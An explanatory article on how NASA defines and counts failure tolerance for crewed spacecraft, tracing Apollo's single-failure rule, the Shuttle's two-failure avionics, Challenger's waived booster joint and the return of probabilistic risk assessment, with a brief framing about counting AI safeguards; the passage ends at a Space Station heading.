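# NASA's failure-tolerance rules for crewed spacecraft and what they imply for counting AI safeguards

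## What failure tolerance means and how failures are counted

Failure tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing what is needed after some of its parts fail. Engineers express it as a whole number. A spacecraft that keeps its crew alive after any one failure is single-failure tolerant, and one that does so after any two is two-failure tolerant. NASA formally uses this number in human-rating, its process for certifying that a space system is safe enough to carry people on a defined mission. The required number has changed over the decades. NASA now requires at least one and leaves anything beyond that to analysis of the particular design. AI developers now face a similar question, since some policies judge safety partly by the number of safeguards against a given harm.

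NASA expects a human-rated system not only to survive failures but also to suit the people aboard, make good use of their abilities, and provide a way to recover them from an emergency.

### Basic terms

The current definitions come from *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, which NASA (2023) produced by moving older requirements into a separate standard without changing them. A failure is defined as the inability of a system, or any part of it, to perform its required function within specified limits. A valve that opens halfway has failed if the specification requires it to open fully. "Fault" is a broader term that covers any undesired state of the system as well as the immediate cause of a failure. A damaged circuit trace is a fault, and if it causes the computer to stop working, that is a failure. Many engineers write "fault tolerance" where the standard uses "failure tolerance",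 usually with the same meaning.

A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or an unplanned loss of a major element of the crewed system that could do so. Loss of crew (LOC) covers only the human outcome. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) defines it as death or permanently debilitating injury to one or more crew members. Engineers normally quote LOC as a probability per mission.

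Most failure tolerance comes from redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a job. A string is one complete chain of equipment that can perform a function alone. For a thruster, that might be the computer that commands it, the wiring, the power supply, the valves and the nozzle. Similar redundancy adds another string of the same design, while dissimilar redundancy adds a different design that does the same job. NASA's example of dissimilar redundancy is the Russian Soyuz capsule, which can fall back on a simpler ballistic entry if its main attitude control fails during descent.

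A copy of a part protects well against random wear but poorly against conditions nobody foresaw, because the copy meets the same conditions and responds in the same way. In the clearest case, several computers running the same program hit the same unexpected condition at the same moment and can all stop working. NASA's *HR-31*, a page of guidance for software engineers, calls this the "most insidious" way for flight software to fail.

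It is also an example of a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant units together. Using different designs helps, but does not rule it out. NASA gives the example of dissimilar backups that all draw power through one conduit, so cutting the conduit disables them all. NASA's *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026) reports that on some past hardware, the designers left the exact routing of wires to the assembly technicians, who bundled the redundant harnesses together for simplicity.

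Some items cannot sensibly have a backup. A second pressure hull around the cabin, for example, would add a lot of mass and new complications. For these items NASA accepts design for minimum risk, which means controlling the hazard through margins, approved standards, testing and inspection. Primary structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurized lines are exempt from the failure-tolerance requirement if their hazards are controlled this way. Other hazards can qualify only if the director of the Johnson Space Center accepts the risk to the crew and the Technical Authorities agree. These are NASA officials whose funding does not come from the program they oversee.

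### One, two and three strings

Take a function whose loss would kill the crew, such as turning a capsule so that its heat shield faces the right way for reentry. Suppose that each string can perform the function alone, that a failed string does nothing, and that no event disables two strings at once.

| Strings at launch | After the first failure | After the second | After the third | Tolerance |
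|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Function lost | | | Zero-failure |
| Two | One string left; crew heads home | Function lost | | Single-failure |
| Three | Two strings left; mission continues | One string left; crew heads home | Function lost | Two-failure |

After its first failure, the two-string capsule still turns as well as before, but it now has zero failure tolerance. NASA's flight rules have traditionally treated that as the end of the mission. According to NASA's propulsion standard, the crew then heads for Earth or a safe haven as soon as possible, to leave less time for a second failure. NASA calls the result loss of mission, meaning that the crew did not complete the main objectives. A third string protects the crew against a second failure and lets them continue the mission after the first, but it requires more engineering work, more money and a longer schedule.

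Engineers call the three-string pattern "fail-operational, fail-safe" because the mission can continue after the first failure and the crew can still return safely after the second. The term doesn't specify the equipment, so two full strings plus a crude backup that can only get the crew home would qualify, as would three equal strings.

*Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless et al., 2024), a NASA guide to designing onboard computers and data networks, gives the general rule that a system must have its vital functions spread across at least *f* + 1 parts that fail independently to survive *f* failures.

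### What goes into the count

These counts depend on the assumptions made before the table, and different assumptions would give the same hardware a different number. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) has an entry on this problem, "Ambiguous Fault Tolerance Requirements", which followed a review of the CALIPSO satellite's propulsion.

Hodson and colleagues divide a spacecraft's electronics into fault containment regions, each a set of components that a single fault can affect because they share hardware. Any number of component failures inside one region counts as one failure. Three computers that draw power from the same supply are therefore a single region, and their failure tolerance is zero. Designers also may not define a "component" as one chip or card and then claim that the system tolerates a failure that could disable the whole box.

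NASA does not count some mishaps toward the number of failures a system must tolerate, so a single-failure-tolerant spacecraft has to survive certain pairs of mishaps. Radiation in space regularly disrupts electronics for a moment, and the system must keep working through these disruptions even after a hardware failure has disabled one of its units. The design must also tolerate at least one inadvertent action by the crew or ground controllers, even after one system has failed.

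The example also assumed that a failed string stops sending commands. A failed computer can instead keep running and send wrong ones. In a set of three, the two working computers can outvote it, but if only two computers remain and they disagree, voting cannot determine which is right. The same three computers may therefore be two-failure tolerant if failed computers stop sending commands, but only single-failure tolerant if they send wrong ones. Hodson and colleagues accept mixed ratings of this kind, provided the designers justify them and list the failures the system should survive in a document called the failure hypothesis.

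The number of failures a system can tolerate also depends on where its boundary is drawn. NASA applies its requirement to the whole space system, which includes mission control and communications as well as the spacecraft. A lunar habitat with one cooling loop would have zero failure tolerance if assessed alone. But if a working return vehicle is parked nearby, and the habitat warms slowly enough for the crew to leave, losing the loop ends the mission without harming anyone, so the habitat and vehicle together tolerate one failure. NASA allows an early return that uses normal systems to count toward failure tolerance. Help from Earth counts for less, because Bayt requires deep-space systems to be able to perform the functions that keep the crew alive without any link to Earth, with some latitude for slow hazards when a return vehicle is present.

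Designers and NASA must also agree on which failures are credible. NASA's propulsion standard excludes strikes by micrometeoroids or orbital debris, given the vehicle's shielding, and structural failure of tanks, lines and housings that qualify for design for minimum risk. These failures are still possible, but NASA judges that shielding or margin has already dealt with them. A designer who needs to save mass may be tempted to raise a system's failure tolerance on paper by declaring an inconvenient failure not credible. Hodson and colleagues avoid the word "credibility" because they consider it "easily abused".

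NASA restricts where design for minimum risk applies. In propulsion, rigid pressurized parts such as combustion chambers can qualify. Flexible hoses and bellows cannot, because they have a notable history of failing in service, and neither can functional failures such as a valve sticking shut. NASA does not recognize design for minimum risk as a hazard control for software, where it can at most support a request for a variance.

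Whether a stowed spare can do the work of a second string depends on whether the crew can install it in time. A replacement pump that takes three hours to install can do so if the cabin stays habitable for two days after the installed pump stops, but not if the crew has only ten minutes. NASA accepts this reasoning for software, where a system with no redundancy is failure tolerant if it can recover before the hazard takes effect. It is more reluctant to accept it for hardware. Bayt lists timely repair among the points to address when a program requests an exemption from the failure-tolerance requirement, and the program must consider spare parts, tools, procedures and training. That suggests a stowed spare does not meet the requirement by itself.

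NASA does not count escape and emergency equipment, including launch abort systems, toward failure tolerance. It reasons that such equipment cannot be relied on to prevent the event that sets off the emergency. For example, a fire can grow too large for an extinguisher to put out. NASA's human-rating standard gives pressure suits worn during reentry as an example of dissimilar redundancy against loss of cabin pressure, but shortly afterward it lists launch and entry pressure suits among the emergency equipment that does not count, so two careful readers could reach different failure-tolerance counts for the same capsule.

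### A number of failures or a probability of loss

A safety rule can require a spacecraft to survive a set number of failures, or it can limit the probability of losing the crew. Engineers estimate that probability with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the chances of individual failures and events. As Hodson and colleagues describe it, NASA's version covers every onboard subsystem, includes common causes of failure, and gives each input an uncertainty range. It also includes possible responses by the crew and the ground, such as evacuating in a lifeboat. Escape equipment can therefore lower the estimated probability of loss without increasing the number of failures the spacecraft is counted as tolerating.

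A spacecraft can tolerate more failures than another and still be more likely to lose its crew. In an invented example, capsule A has one string for a vital function, so it can't survive a failure, but the string has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during the mission. Capsule B has three badly made strings, so it can survive any two failures, but each string has an independent 1 in 5 chance of failing. All three fail on 1 mission in 125 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5), so B loses its crew 800 times as often as A. Any cause that could make several strings fail together would raise B's risk further.

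If the figure of 1 in 100,000 is right, A is clearly the better choice on probability alone. But nobody will have flown that string 100,000 times to check, so the estimate has to come from tests, the record of similar equipment, and judgment about how far either applies. If the true chance is 1 in 50, A is the more dangerous capsule, and it has no backup. Under the current standard, A would need an exemption to fly, however good its estimated figure.

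Hodson and colleagues showed how much one assumption can change such an estimate. They modeled a simple system, with a primary computer and a backup, in two ways. In one model, the backup took over after every failure of the primary. In the other, it could not detect all of them. The first model predicted 62% higher reliability over one year. Perfect detection is a generous assumption, since engineers typically assume that built-in self-tests and watchdog timers, which trip when a computer stops responding, catch fewer than half of all failures.

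NASA therefore sets both a minimum failure tolerance and a probability requirement. The minimum stops designers from arguing that a component is too reliable to fail. The probability requirement can require a system to tolerate more failures than the minimum if one backup does not reduce the risk enough. NASA does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient to establish that a system is safe, and redundancy alone does not meet the intent of the failure-tolerance requirement.

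## Apollo: no single failure may kill the crew

NASA's Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, began with limits on what one failure could do and target probabilities for bringing the crew home. NASA kept the single-failure limits throughout but gave up estimating the overall probability.

NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston developed the Apollo spacecraft. Kleinknecht, who worked there, wrote in *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity* that a single failure should not kill a crew member or stop the mission, and that a second failure in the same area should not prevent a successful abort. This rule applied only "if it could be made so". The protection against a first failure was firmer. Gary Johnson, an engineer who joined the center in 1964, recalls in NASA's *Gary Johnson* (2018), a paper of lessons from his career, that a safety-critical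 function had to be fail-safe and have no single-point failure, meaning no one failure that could disable it.

Kleinknecht's version closely resembles "fail-operational, fail-safe", but that label seems to have come after Apollo. He doesn't use it, and Johnson uses only "fail-safe" for the Apollo requirement. Jones (2019), in *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*, quotes both terms as requirements for the Space Shuttle's subsystems. Green, Havenhill, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Human Spaceflight*, also associate two-failure tolerance with the Shuttle and the Space Station, and describe Apollo as relying on dissimilar redundancy and tested margins. Somebody on Apollo may have used the phrase, but the idea was then a goal that designers could set aside where it was impractical.

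### Simple designs, doubled

The Apollo spacecraft had three parts. The command module was the capsule that brought the crew home, the service module behind it held the main engine and most of the power supply, and the lunar module took two astronauts down to the surface.

In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low summed up the design method as "Build it simple and then double up". The engines burned propellants that ignite on contact, so they needed no igniter. The command module had twelve small thrusters to turn itself during reentry, and any maneuver needed only one set of six. It also had two cooling loops, and the second could cool enough equipment for a safe return, though not everything the first did.

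The lunar module had a second guidance system that could take it back to orbit if the first failed. The two had entirely different hardware and software, although Kleinknecht notes that they were not chosen mainly to protect against shared design faults.

Explosive charges separated the stages and released the parachutes, and a charge that fired early could be as deadly as one that never fired. *Apollo Experience Report* (Johnson, 1975) lists the rules for the equipment that set them off. No single failure could trigger a function such as stage separation early, or prevent it. Each function had two electrically isolated systems with separate power, and the redundant firing circuits ran through separate connectors. Where two relays had to close in turn, the designers mounted them at right angles so that vibration along one axis was less likely to close both.

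Finding the single-point failures took years. In March 1964 NASA reviewers found that the contractor's solid-state design was needlessly complex and that many single failures could make it act out of sequence. The contractor switched to relays, which needed fewer components. In 1965 a review of the wiring diagrams found one connector whose failure alone could have started an abort. NASA also made exceptions in a few controllers, where it let the two redundant systems share a box to save space and time.

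The designers did not plan on repairs in flight. Spare parts took up room, but a larger objection was that the extra connectors and test points would make the equipment less reliable. Apollo missions were short enough for installed backups to suffice, and engineers on the ground could diagnose faults from telemetry.

### Three fuel cells but two buses

According to NASA's paper by Johnson, Apollo's designers based the number of backups for each system on how critical its function was, how much flight experience the equipment had, and how mature the technology was.

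Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, were new to aerospace, so the spacecraft carried three. The main buses, the shared lines that distribute the electricity, were proven technology, so it had two. For the same reason, it had three inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, but only two alternating-current buses. One inverter always stayed offline as a spare.

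Low wrote that one fuel cell could bring the spacecraft back from the Moon. The power supply could therefore survive two fuel-cell failures, but the remaining cell could not help a crew that had lost both main buses. Counting only the cells would have overstated the power system's failure tolerance. The designers accepted having fewer buses than cells because they had better evidence that buses worked. The Shuttle's designers later added another level.

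NASA also sometimes chose familiar hardware over a simpler design. In June 1965 it turned down a proposal to combine the many sequencing controllers into fewer boxes, which would have saved weight and removed some single-point failures. Johnson reports that managers expected more assurance from experience with the existing hardware. They removed the single-point failures from that hardware instead.

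### Valves that can fail in two ways

A valve can stick open or closed, and a backup for one of these failures can make the other more likely. If two valves sit in series, one after the other on the same pipe, either can stop the flow, so one stuck open does no harm, but one stuck closed blocks the pipe. With two valves in parallel, on separate branches, either can let the propellant through, but one stuck open keeps it flowing.

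Apollo's designers combined the two arrangements. In the simplest version, the pipe splits into two branches with two valves on each. If one valve sticks closed, the other branch still works, and if one sticks open, the other valve on its branch can still shut it. The table shows the effect using invented figures, assuming each valve has an independent 1 in 100 chance of sticking open and the same chance of sticking closed.

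| Arrangement | Flow cannot be stopped | Flow cannot be started |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two in series | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Two in parallel | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two branches, each with two in series | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 2,500 |

Of these arrangements, only the four valves survive any single failure of either kind, though the best pair for each kind protects better against that kind alone. Feltz describes series and parallel regulators and check valves on the service module's main engine in *Apollo Design Features*. He was the chief Apollo engineer at North American Aviation, which built the command and service modules. Low mentions the same technique for electrical parts such as capacitors and diodes.

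### Engines and structures without a backup

The spacecraft had only one main engine, although it had to work at any time during the flight and the crew needed it to get home from lunar orbit. North American considered using several engines but chose one because of weight and reliability. Feltz estimated that each extra pound landed on the Moon and brought back would add nearly 500 pounds at takeoff. Several engines would also have needed more plumbing and controls, which could fail too.

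A free-return trajectory gave the crew some protection if the main engine failed. The spacecraft would swing around the Moon and head back to Earth with only small corrections, which the maneuvering thrusters could make. That protection ended once the crew entered lunar orbit.

The lunar module's ascent engine was a starker case, because the crew had no other way off the surface if it failed. During the descent, they could still drop the lower stage and fly the upper one back to orbit. *A Perspective on the Human-Rating Process of U.S. Spacecraft* (Zupp, 1995) reports that managers judged the cost of a backup for the ascent from the surface prohibitive. They relied on heavy testing and a simple engine that used gas pressure instead of pumps to feed the propellants. Low lists 153 minutes of tests for the ascent propulsion system and nearly 25 hours for the service module's. So the rule that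 no single failure should kill the crew had an exception at one of the most dangerous points of the mission.

Structures also had no backups, because duplicates would have been too heavy. The command module had one heat shield and one pressure vessel around the cabin. Engineers relied instead on margins and tests, including dropping the module 48 times onto land and 52 times onto water. NASA would now call this approach "design for minimum risk."

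Parachutes were easier to back up. The capsule had three main parachutes and could land safely on two, at about 30 feet per second instead of 24. Apollo 15 needed the spare when one collapsed at 6,000 feet. Rice (1975), in a separate *Apollo Experience Report* volume on safety, identifies burning fuel dumped from the capsule's thrusters as the most probable cause. The other two parachutes hung above the same thrusters, so having three did not by itself rule out losing more than one.

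### The reliability targets

Feltz gives Apollo's overall targets as a 0.900 probability of mission success and a 0.999 probability of crew safety. These targets allowed 1 mission in 10 to fail, but only 1 in 1,000 to lose its crew.

Engineers divided these figures among the spacecraft's functions. Johnson's NASA paper gives the example of the service module after it separates from the command module, shortly before reentry. The service module's reliability target for that phase was 0.999985, or 15 failures in a million missions.

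Targets for individual functions must be so high because the risks accumulate. If a crew depends on *n* independent functions with reliabilities *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the chance that all of them work is *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ. If every function had a target of 0.999985 and any failure killed the crew, 66 functions would use up almost the whole allowance of 1 loss in 1,000.

Confirming a failure rate of 15 in a million with 95% confidence would take about 200,000 trials without a failure. The targets were more useful for comparing designs. Kleinknecht describes engineers weighing performance against reliability to decide how much redundancy a system needed within the limits of time, cost and weight.

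### Why NASA dropped the overall estimate

NASA also tried to estimate the probability that a whole mission would succeed. According to Jones, the estimate was "less than 5 percent". The NASA Administrator feared that publishing it could do "irreparable harm", and NASA canceled the work. The exact figure may be unreliable, since NASA's 2002 guide to probabilistic risk assessment introduces a similar story with "Legend has it".

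Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the estimates came out so low because the analysts used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for the subsystems when they should have used average ones. This pessimism compounds across subsystems. If a mission depends on 50 subsystems and each has a 1 in 200 chance of failing, it succeeds about 78% of the time. If an analyst enters 1 in 20 for each, to be safe, the estimate falls to about 8%.

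Jones puts more weight on the effort people made once they understood the danger. That surely helped, but the flight record is hard to reconcile with the 5% estimate. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so. If each crew had only a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million.

The same record is much less informative about whether Apollo met its crew-safety target. All nine crews that flew to the Moon came back, but even if each crew had a 1 in 10 chance of being lost, all nine would return nearly 40% of the time. The record also excludes the 1967 launch-pad fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test.

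Before each mission, NASA's safety office still wrote an assessment of the remaining hazards and the reasons for accepting them. Rice reproduces the Apollo 16 list of 22 concerns, which ranged from a scratched window shade to a docking ring that might fail to separate. These assessments did not combine the hazards into one probability of losing the crew.

For the hardware, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. This method suited a single-failure rule because it takes failures one at a time. But Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that it does not show how likely the whole system is to fail, or how much of the risk comes from backups failing together.

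### Apollo 10, Apollo 12 and Skylab 3

In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a rehearsal for the landing. While they orbited the Moon, a short circuit in a hydrogen pump disabled one of their three fuel cells. Soon afterward, an alarm sounded for a second cell, whose temperature had begun to swing. The crew reduced the electrical load slightly and the cell kept working.

Engineers had about six weeks between flights to find out whether the swings could destroy a cell. They found that a small disturbance could start them if the load was high enough and the temperature low enough, but that the swings would stay within limits. Low does not connect the swings with the first failure, but losing one cell shifts its load to the others, so the two events may not have been independent.

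Johnson concluded that critical systems should tolerate two failures, and that supplies such as electrical power need another level of backup beyond Earth orbit. He thought that without redundant fuel cells the crew would not have had enough power to return.

Redundant fuel cells helped Apollo 12 much less. Lightning struck the rocket 36 seconds after launch in November 1969. The voltage spike tripped the overload sensors on all three cells, which disconnected them from the main buses at the same time even though they still worked. A second strike 16 seconds later upset the inertial platform, the spacecraft's reference for which way it was pointing.

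Batteries in the command module supplied some power while the crew reconnected the fuel cells. The rocket stayed on course because the computer in the launch vehicle was steering. The command module's computer, the backup for steering, had stopped working at the first strike. According to NASA's paper, backups for critical functions should be dissimilar, in different parts of the vehicle, or both. The following April, Apollo 13 lost all three fuel cells after an oxygen tank exploded, and the crew survived by using the lunar module.

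The third case comes from Skylab, NASA's first space station, whose crews traveled in Apollo command and service modules. The service module had four clusters of maneuvering thrusters. In July 1973 one cluster began leaking as the Skylab 3 crew approached the station, and they docked using the other three, which they had not trained to do. Five days later a second cluster leaked.

Two leaks suggested a common cause that might disable the remaining thruster clusters, so NASA began preparing a rescue capsule with two extra couches. Engineers then concluded that the leaks were unrelated. The first came from a valve, and the second most likely from an improperly tightened pipe connector. The crew stayed aboard, and if another cluster failed, they could use the command module's own thrusters to leave orbit.

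The connector had two seals, a metal one and a rubber O-ring behind it. Tests showed that a connector tightened only by hand would pass the preflight leak check, because the check used helium, which the O-ring could hold even when the metal seal was loose. In flight the pipe carried nitrogen tetroxide, which attacked that type of rubber, so the O-ring could not replace the metal seal.

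## From the Space Shuttle to the 2005 rule: two-failure tolerance becomes the standard

NASA's first plans for the Space Shuttle called for more failure tolerance than the finished vehicle had. In the work statement for Phase B, a set of design studies that ran into 1971, NASA wanted equipment that could continue the mission after its two most critical failures and keep the crew safe after a third. This was written FO/FO/FS, for fail-operational, fail-operational, fail-safe. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy*, an excerpt from a guide to spacecraft computers, NASA had the same formula in mind for a large space station it was then proposing. *Redundancy* adds that such a formula isn't strictly a reliability requirement, because it doesn't include a probability of failure.

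NASA lowered the number to two before it built the Shuttle. A generation later it made two the rule for every crewed spacecraft.

### How three failures became two

Kayton and Klein (1971), in *The Determination of Avionics Redundancy for Minimum Cost*, objected that the usual ways of specifying redundancy left out cost. These were a failure count, such as Apollo's rule against single-point failures, and a target probability. Kayton and Klein worked for the contractor TRW on the Shuttle's avionics (its computers, sensors and other flight electronics). For each type of unit, they added up the costs of purchase, weight, electricity, maintenance and expected failures, then looked for the number of copies that gave the lowest total. They counted $130 million for a lost Orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, and $3.15 million for a mission that had to be flown again, but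 put no dollar value on human lives.

The cheapest Orbiter design had three copies of most safety equipment and four of its central computer and inertial platform. With fewer than three copies, the expected cost of lost vehicles rose steeply. NASA's FO/FO/FS rule added about 10% to the purchase price but left the total cost over ten years about the same. Kayton and Klein estimated that avionics failures would destroy the cheapest Orbiter on 0.014% of flights, or about a 6% chance of at least one loss over the 445 flights they assumed.

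Their result depended on favorable assumptions. Once only two copies of a unit remained, built-in tests had to show which one had failed, and Kayton and Klein assumed these tests would catch at least 90% of failures. They also left out the power distribution system, which later caused some of the Shuttle's worst redundancy problems.

For the computers, surviving three failures meant carrying five machines. Tomayko (1988) reports in *Computers in Spaceflight* that NASA relaxed the requirement to fail-operational, fail-safe because of the equipment and time the stricter version required, which reduced the number to four. Projections for aircraft with computerized controls gave some support for stopping at four. They put losses at three per million flights with three computers and four per billion with four. The fourth computer cut the estimated risk by a factor of 750, though only if the computers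 failed independently.

### Why the Shuttle needed four strings

NASA had long required crews to abort a mission unless they had at least two ways of getting home. A crew therefore needed three at launch to continue the mission after losing one.

Apollo's backup system for returning home could be crude because the capsule only had to come down by parachute in the ocean near the recovery ships. The Shuttle had to glide without power to a 15,000-foot runway, and that landing demanded as much of its equipment as any other part of the flight, so a backup with reduced performance would not be enough. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, part of a NASA account of the Shuttle's avionics, explains that frequent aborts would also have been too expensive for a vehicle meant to serve many customers. NASA therefore required the avionics to support the full mission after any one failure and a safe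 runway landing after any two.

The Shuttle's designers used four strings rather than three because they also needed to tell which string had failed. On earlier programs, faulty built-in test circuits had often flagged good equipment as failed, so the designers preferred to compare the outputs of strings doing the same job and reject the one that differed. Comparing only two strings can't show which is wrong, so three had to remain after the first failure to identify a second.

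The comparison also had to be fast. If a computer wrongly commanded a control surface to swing to its limit, the vehicle could break up within 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight, which was too fast for any pilot to react. The designers let each of the four computers push on the hydraulic actuator separately, so that three good commands would physically overpower a bad one. This design was tested early, when a computer failed just as the test vehicle *Enterprise* separated from its carrier aircraft for its first free flight, and *Enterprise* still landed safely.

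In NASA's paper on his lessons, Gary Johnson gives a different reason for the Shuttle's extra redundancy. Apollo had needed two levels of redundancy, and the Shuttle's avionics got three because the new digital system had no flight experience. The third level also suited an airline-like schedule, since NASA hoped to launch even if one system had failed. His explanation is compatible with the one about runway landings, and both probably mattered.

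The four computers ran the same program, so one software error could disable them all. The Shuttle carried a fifth computer, which at first only managed other systems. Chevers recounts in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a panel reviewing the plans for the landing tests concluded that flying without a backup was an unnecessary risk. NASA gave the fifth computer separately written software that could handle ascent and descent but little else. According to Tomayko, the fifth computer was available because NASA had bought five under the older three-failure rule, and some people at NASA and IBM expected to remove it after the test flights.

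John Garman, a senior NASA software engineer, thought adding the backup probably did "more damage to the system as a whole". He believed it took pressure off the people writing the main program, who no longer had sole responsibility for the crew's survival. Connecting two differently organized programs had also forced compromises in the main one. No crew ever had to switch to the backup in flight, so the flight record doesn't show whether he was right.

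### The dispute over a third power bus

The Orbiter had three fuel cells, three hydraulic systems and three main electrical buses. Early in the design, the contractor's manager for electrical systems and NASA's power engineers advised against the third bus because buses were proven hardware, the same reason Apollo had only two. NASA overruled them. Johnson considers the third bus unnecessary redundancy that added cost and complexity, and complexity brings new ways to fail.

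*Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance* (Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider, 1985) describes nearly the opposite problem. Much of the avionics had four strings but only three power sources, so the designers had to connect some equipment to more than one source. These cross-connections made it hard to work out what two failures together would do.

The thrusters that controlled the Orbiter early in reentry show how a danger could stay hidden when each subsystem looked two-failure tolerant by itself. Four channels of circuits fired the thrusters. Each channel drew power from two sources, so that losing any two sources would disable only two channels, and the other two could normally control the vehicle. Separate equipment monitored the thrusters for leaks and failures, and any two power failures would disable only half of it.

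If one particular pair of power buses failed, two thruster channels would stop, and so would the monitoring of thrusters on a third channel. The computers would interpret the missing readings as a sign that those thrusters were leaking or had failed, and would shut them off. The one remaining set of thrusters would not be enough to control the vehicle.

Johnson's preferred design had only two buses, so a second bus failure would have left no main power, and the design would have needed an explicit exception to the two-failure rule. He would have granted it because the buses had such a good record. Boykin and colleagues also call the loss of two power buses a low-probability event. The disagreement is over whether designers should spend effort on very unlikely pairs of failures, as the two-failure rule largely required.

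### The work of checking pairs of failures

According to Boykin and colleagues, the cleanest way to meet the rule was to have five independent strings and act only when three agreed. The system would then tolerate the first two failures without anyone having to detect them. NASA never seriously considered this for the Orbiter because of the weight and cost. Designers instead used three or four strings, plus software to find failed units and remove them.

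The three-string inertial measurement units, which track the vehicle's position and orientation, were especially troublesome because a second failure left no majority. Boykin and colleagues report that the system could not identify the bad unit in about 0.7% of second failures, and that in 0.15% it could choose the bad one. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that tests and software together would catch only 96 to 98% of failures in a pair of units, which suggests a larger gap than the first two figures do.

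Even four strings did not always protect against two failures. Each rate gyro measured how fast the Orbiter was turning, and the software used the middle reading of three gyros, with a fourth on standby. In steady flight the vehicle hardly turns, so a gyro stuck at zero looks healthy. If two of the three active gyros stick at zero, the middle reading is always zero. When the vehicle starts to turn, the one good gyro's reading differs from the other two, so the software rejects it and brings in the standby. It then rejects the standby, which is also good, for the same reason. Analysis showed that the Orbiter would become unstable during ascent or reentry.

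Engineers changed the software to use all four gyros at once. Simulations then showed that with two gyros stuck, the thrusters could burn up to four times as much propellant, possibly enough to exhaust the supply and cause a loss of control, so the engineers changed the software again.

The program accumulated roughly 700 pages of crew procedures for malfunctions and over 1,000 more for other abnormal conditions. NASA spent more than $1 million, not counting the resulting changes, on an audit to find combinations of failures that the subsystem analyses had missed. Boykin and colleagues wondered whether a fifth string would have been cheaper, but they could not total the cost of the changes, so this remained a guess. Five strings running the same software would still have shared any error in it.

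Donald Slayton, a former astronaut who managed the Shuttle's orbital flight tests, proposed instead that NASA set a probability below which a combination of failures would not require a design change. He complained of the "high cost of worrying improbable possibilities." Boykin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to choose the cutoff and to calculate the probabilities. NASA had to deal with both problems when it later moved toward risk analysis.

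### Exceptions and the booster joint

The two-failure rule never covered the whole Shuttle. Boykin and colleagues state that every system except the primary structure, the heat protection and the pressure vessels had to tolerate failures, and that the avionics had to tolerate two. Even so, the Orbiter's avionics had about 255 documented exceptions.

NASA tracked exceptions with a critical items list. As the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the system, the failure of a Criticality 1 component could by itself destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A Criticality 1R component had a backup, and both had to fail to cause such a loss. Criticality 2 and 2R covered loss of the mission in the same way, and Criticality 3 was everything else. Analysts had to assume the worst conditions. Any component that was not fail-safe became a Criticality 1 item and needed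 a waiver before it could fly.

The two solid rocket boosters supplied most of the thrust at liftoff, and the crew had no way to escape if one failed. Zupp reports that NASA had considered ways to stop a booster's thrust in flight, such as blowing off its front end or its nozzle. Managers decided that the added danger and complexity would be worse than the low failure rate they expected of solid rockets. They set stricter requirements for parts they considered high-risk, including the seals between the booster's segments.

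Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to contain the hot gas. NASA first classified the joint as 1R because it expected the second ring to hold if the first leaked. But pressure from the burning propellant bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill, and tests indicated that the second ring might then fail to seal it. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. In March 1983 it waived the fail-safe requirement, and the Shuttle kept flying with the same design.

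On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had warned against launching in such cold weather. Cold stiffens rubber, and it affected both rings, so the second was a doubtful backup even apart from the bending of the joint. Skylab's engineers had made a similar mistake with the rubber seal in a pipe connector.

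The Presidential Commission traced the problem to a faulty joint design. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had failed to recognize the fault, then failed to correct it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. NASA's own list had correctly shown the joint as lacking a reliable backup for three years before the accident, but the waiver allowed flights to continue.

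### How Challenger brought back PRA

NASA had played down numerical estimates of risk since Apollo. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, writes that early assessments of the Shuttle rested on expert judgment. However, Zupp's report mentions that probabilistic assessments were used during the Shuttle's definition phase to decide where to add margin.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 250 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also cited a safety officer's finding that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried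 no crews and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was necessarily very close to 1.

The Shuttle's flight record could not have settled which figure was right. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew, and a run like that would happen 79% of the time even if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated. Managers could easily have taken those flights as support for their own figure.

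After the accident, NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for the Shuttle and later for the Space Station and some uncrewed missions. Its risk estimates did not replace the failure-tolerance requirements.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, close to the engineers' estimate. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up during reentry because foam from the external tank had damaged the heat protection on its wing. NASA had worked hard to make the avionics survive two failures, but both accidents began elsewhere. *Challenger*'s started at a joint with a waiver, and *Columbia*'s started in heat protection that the failure-tolerance requirement did not cover.

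### The Space Station

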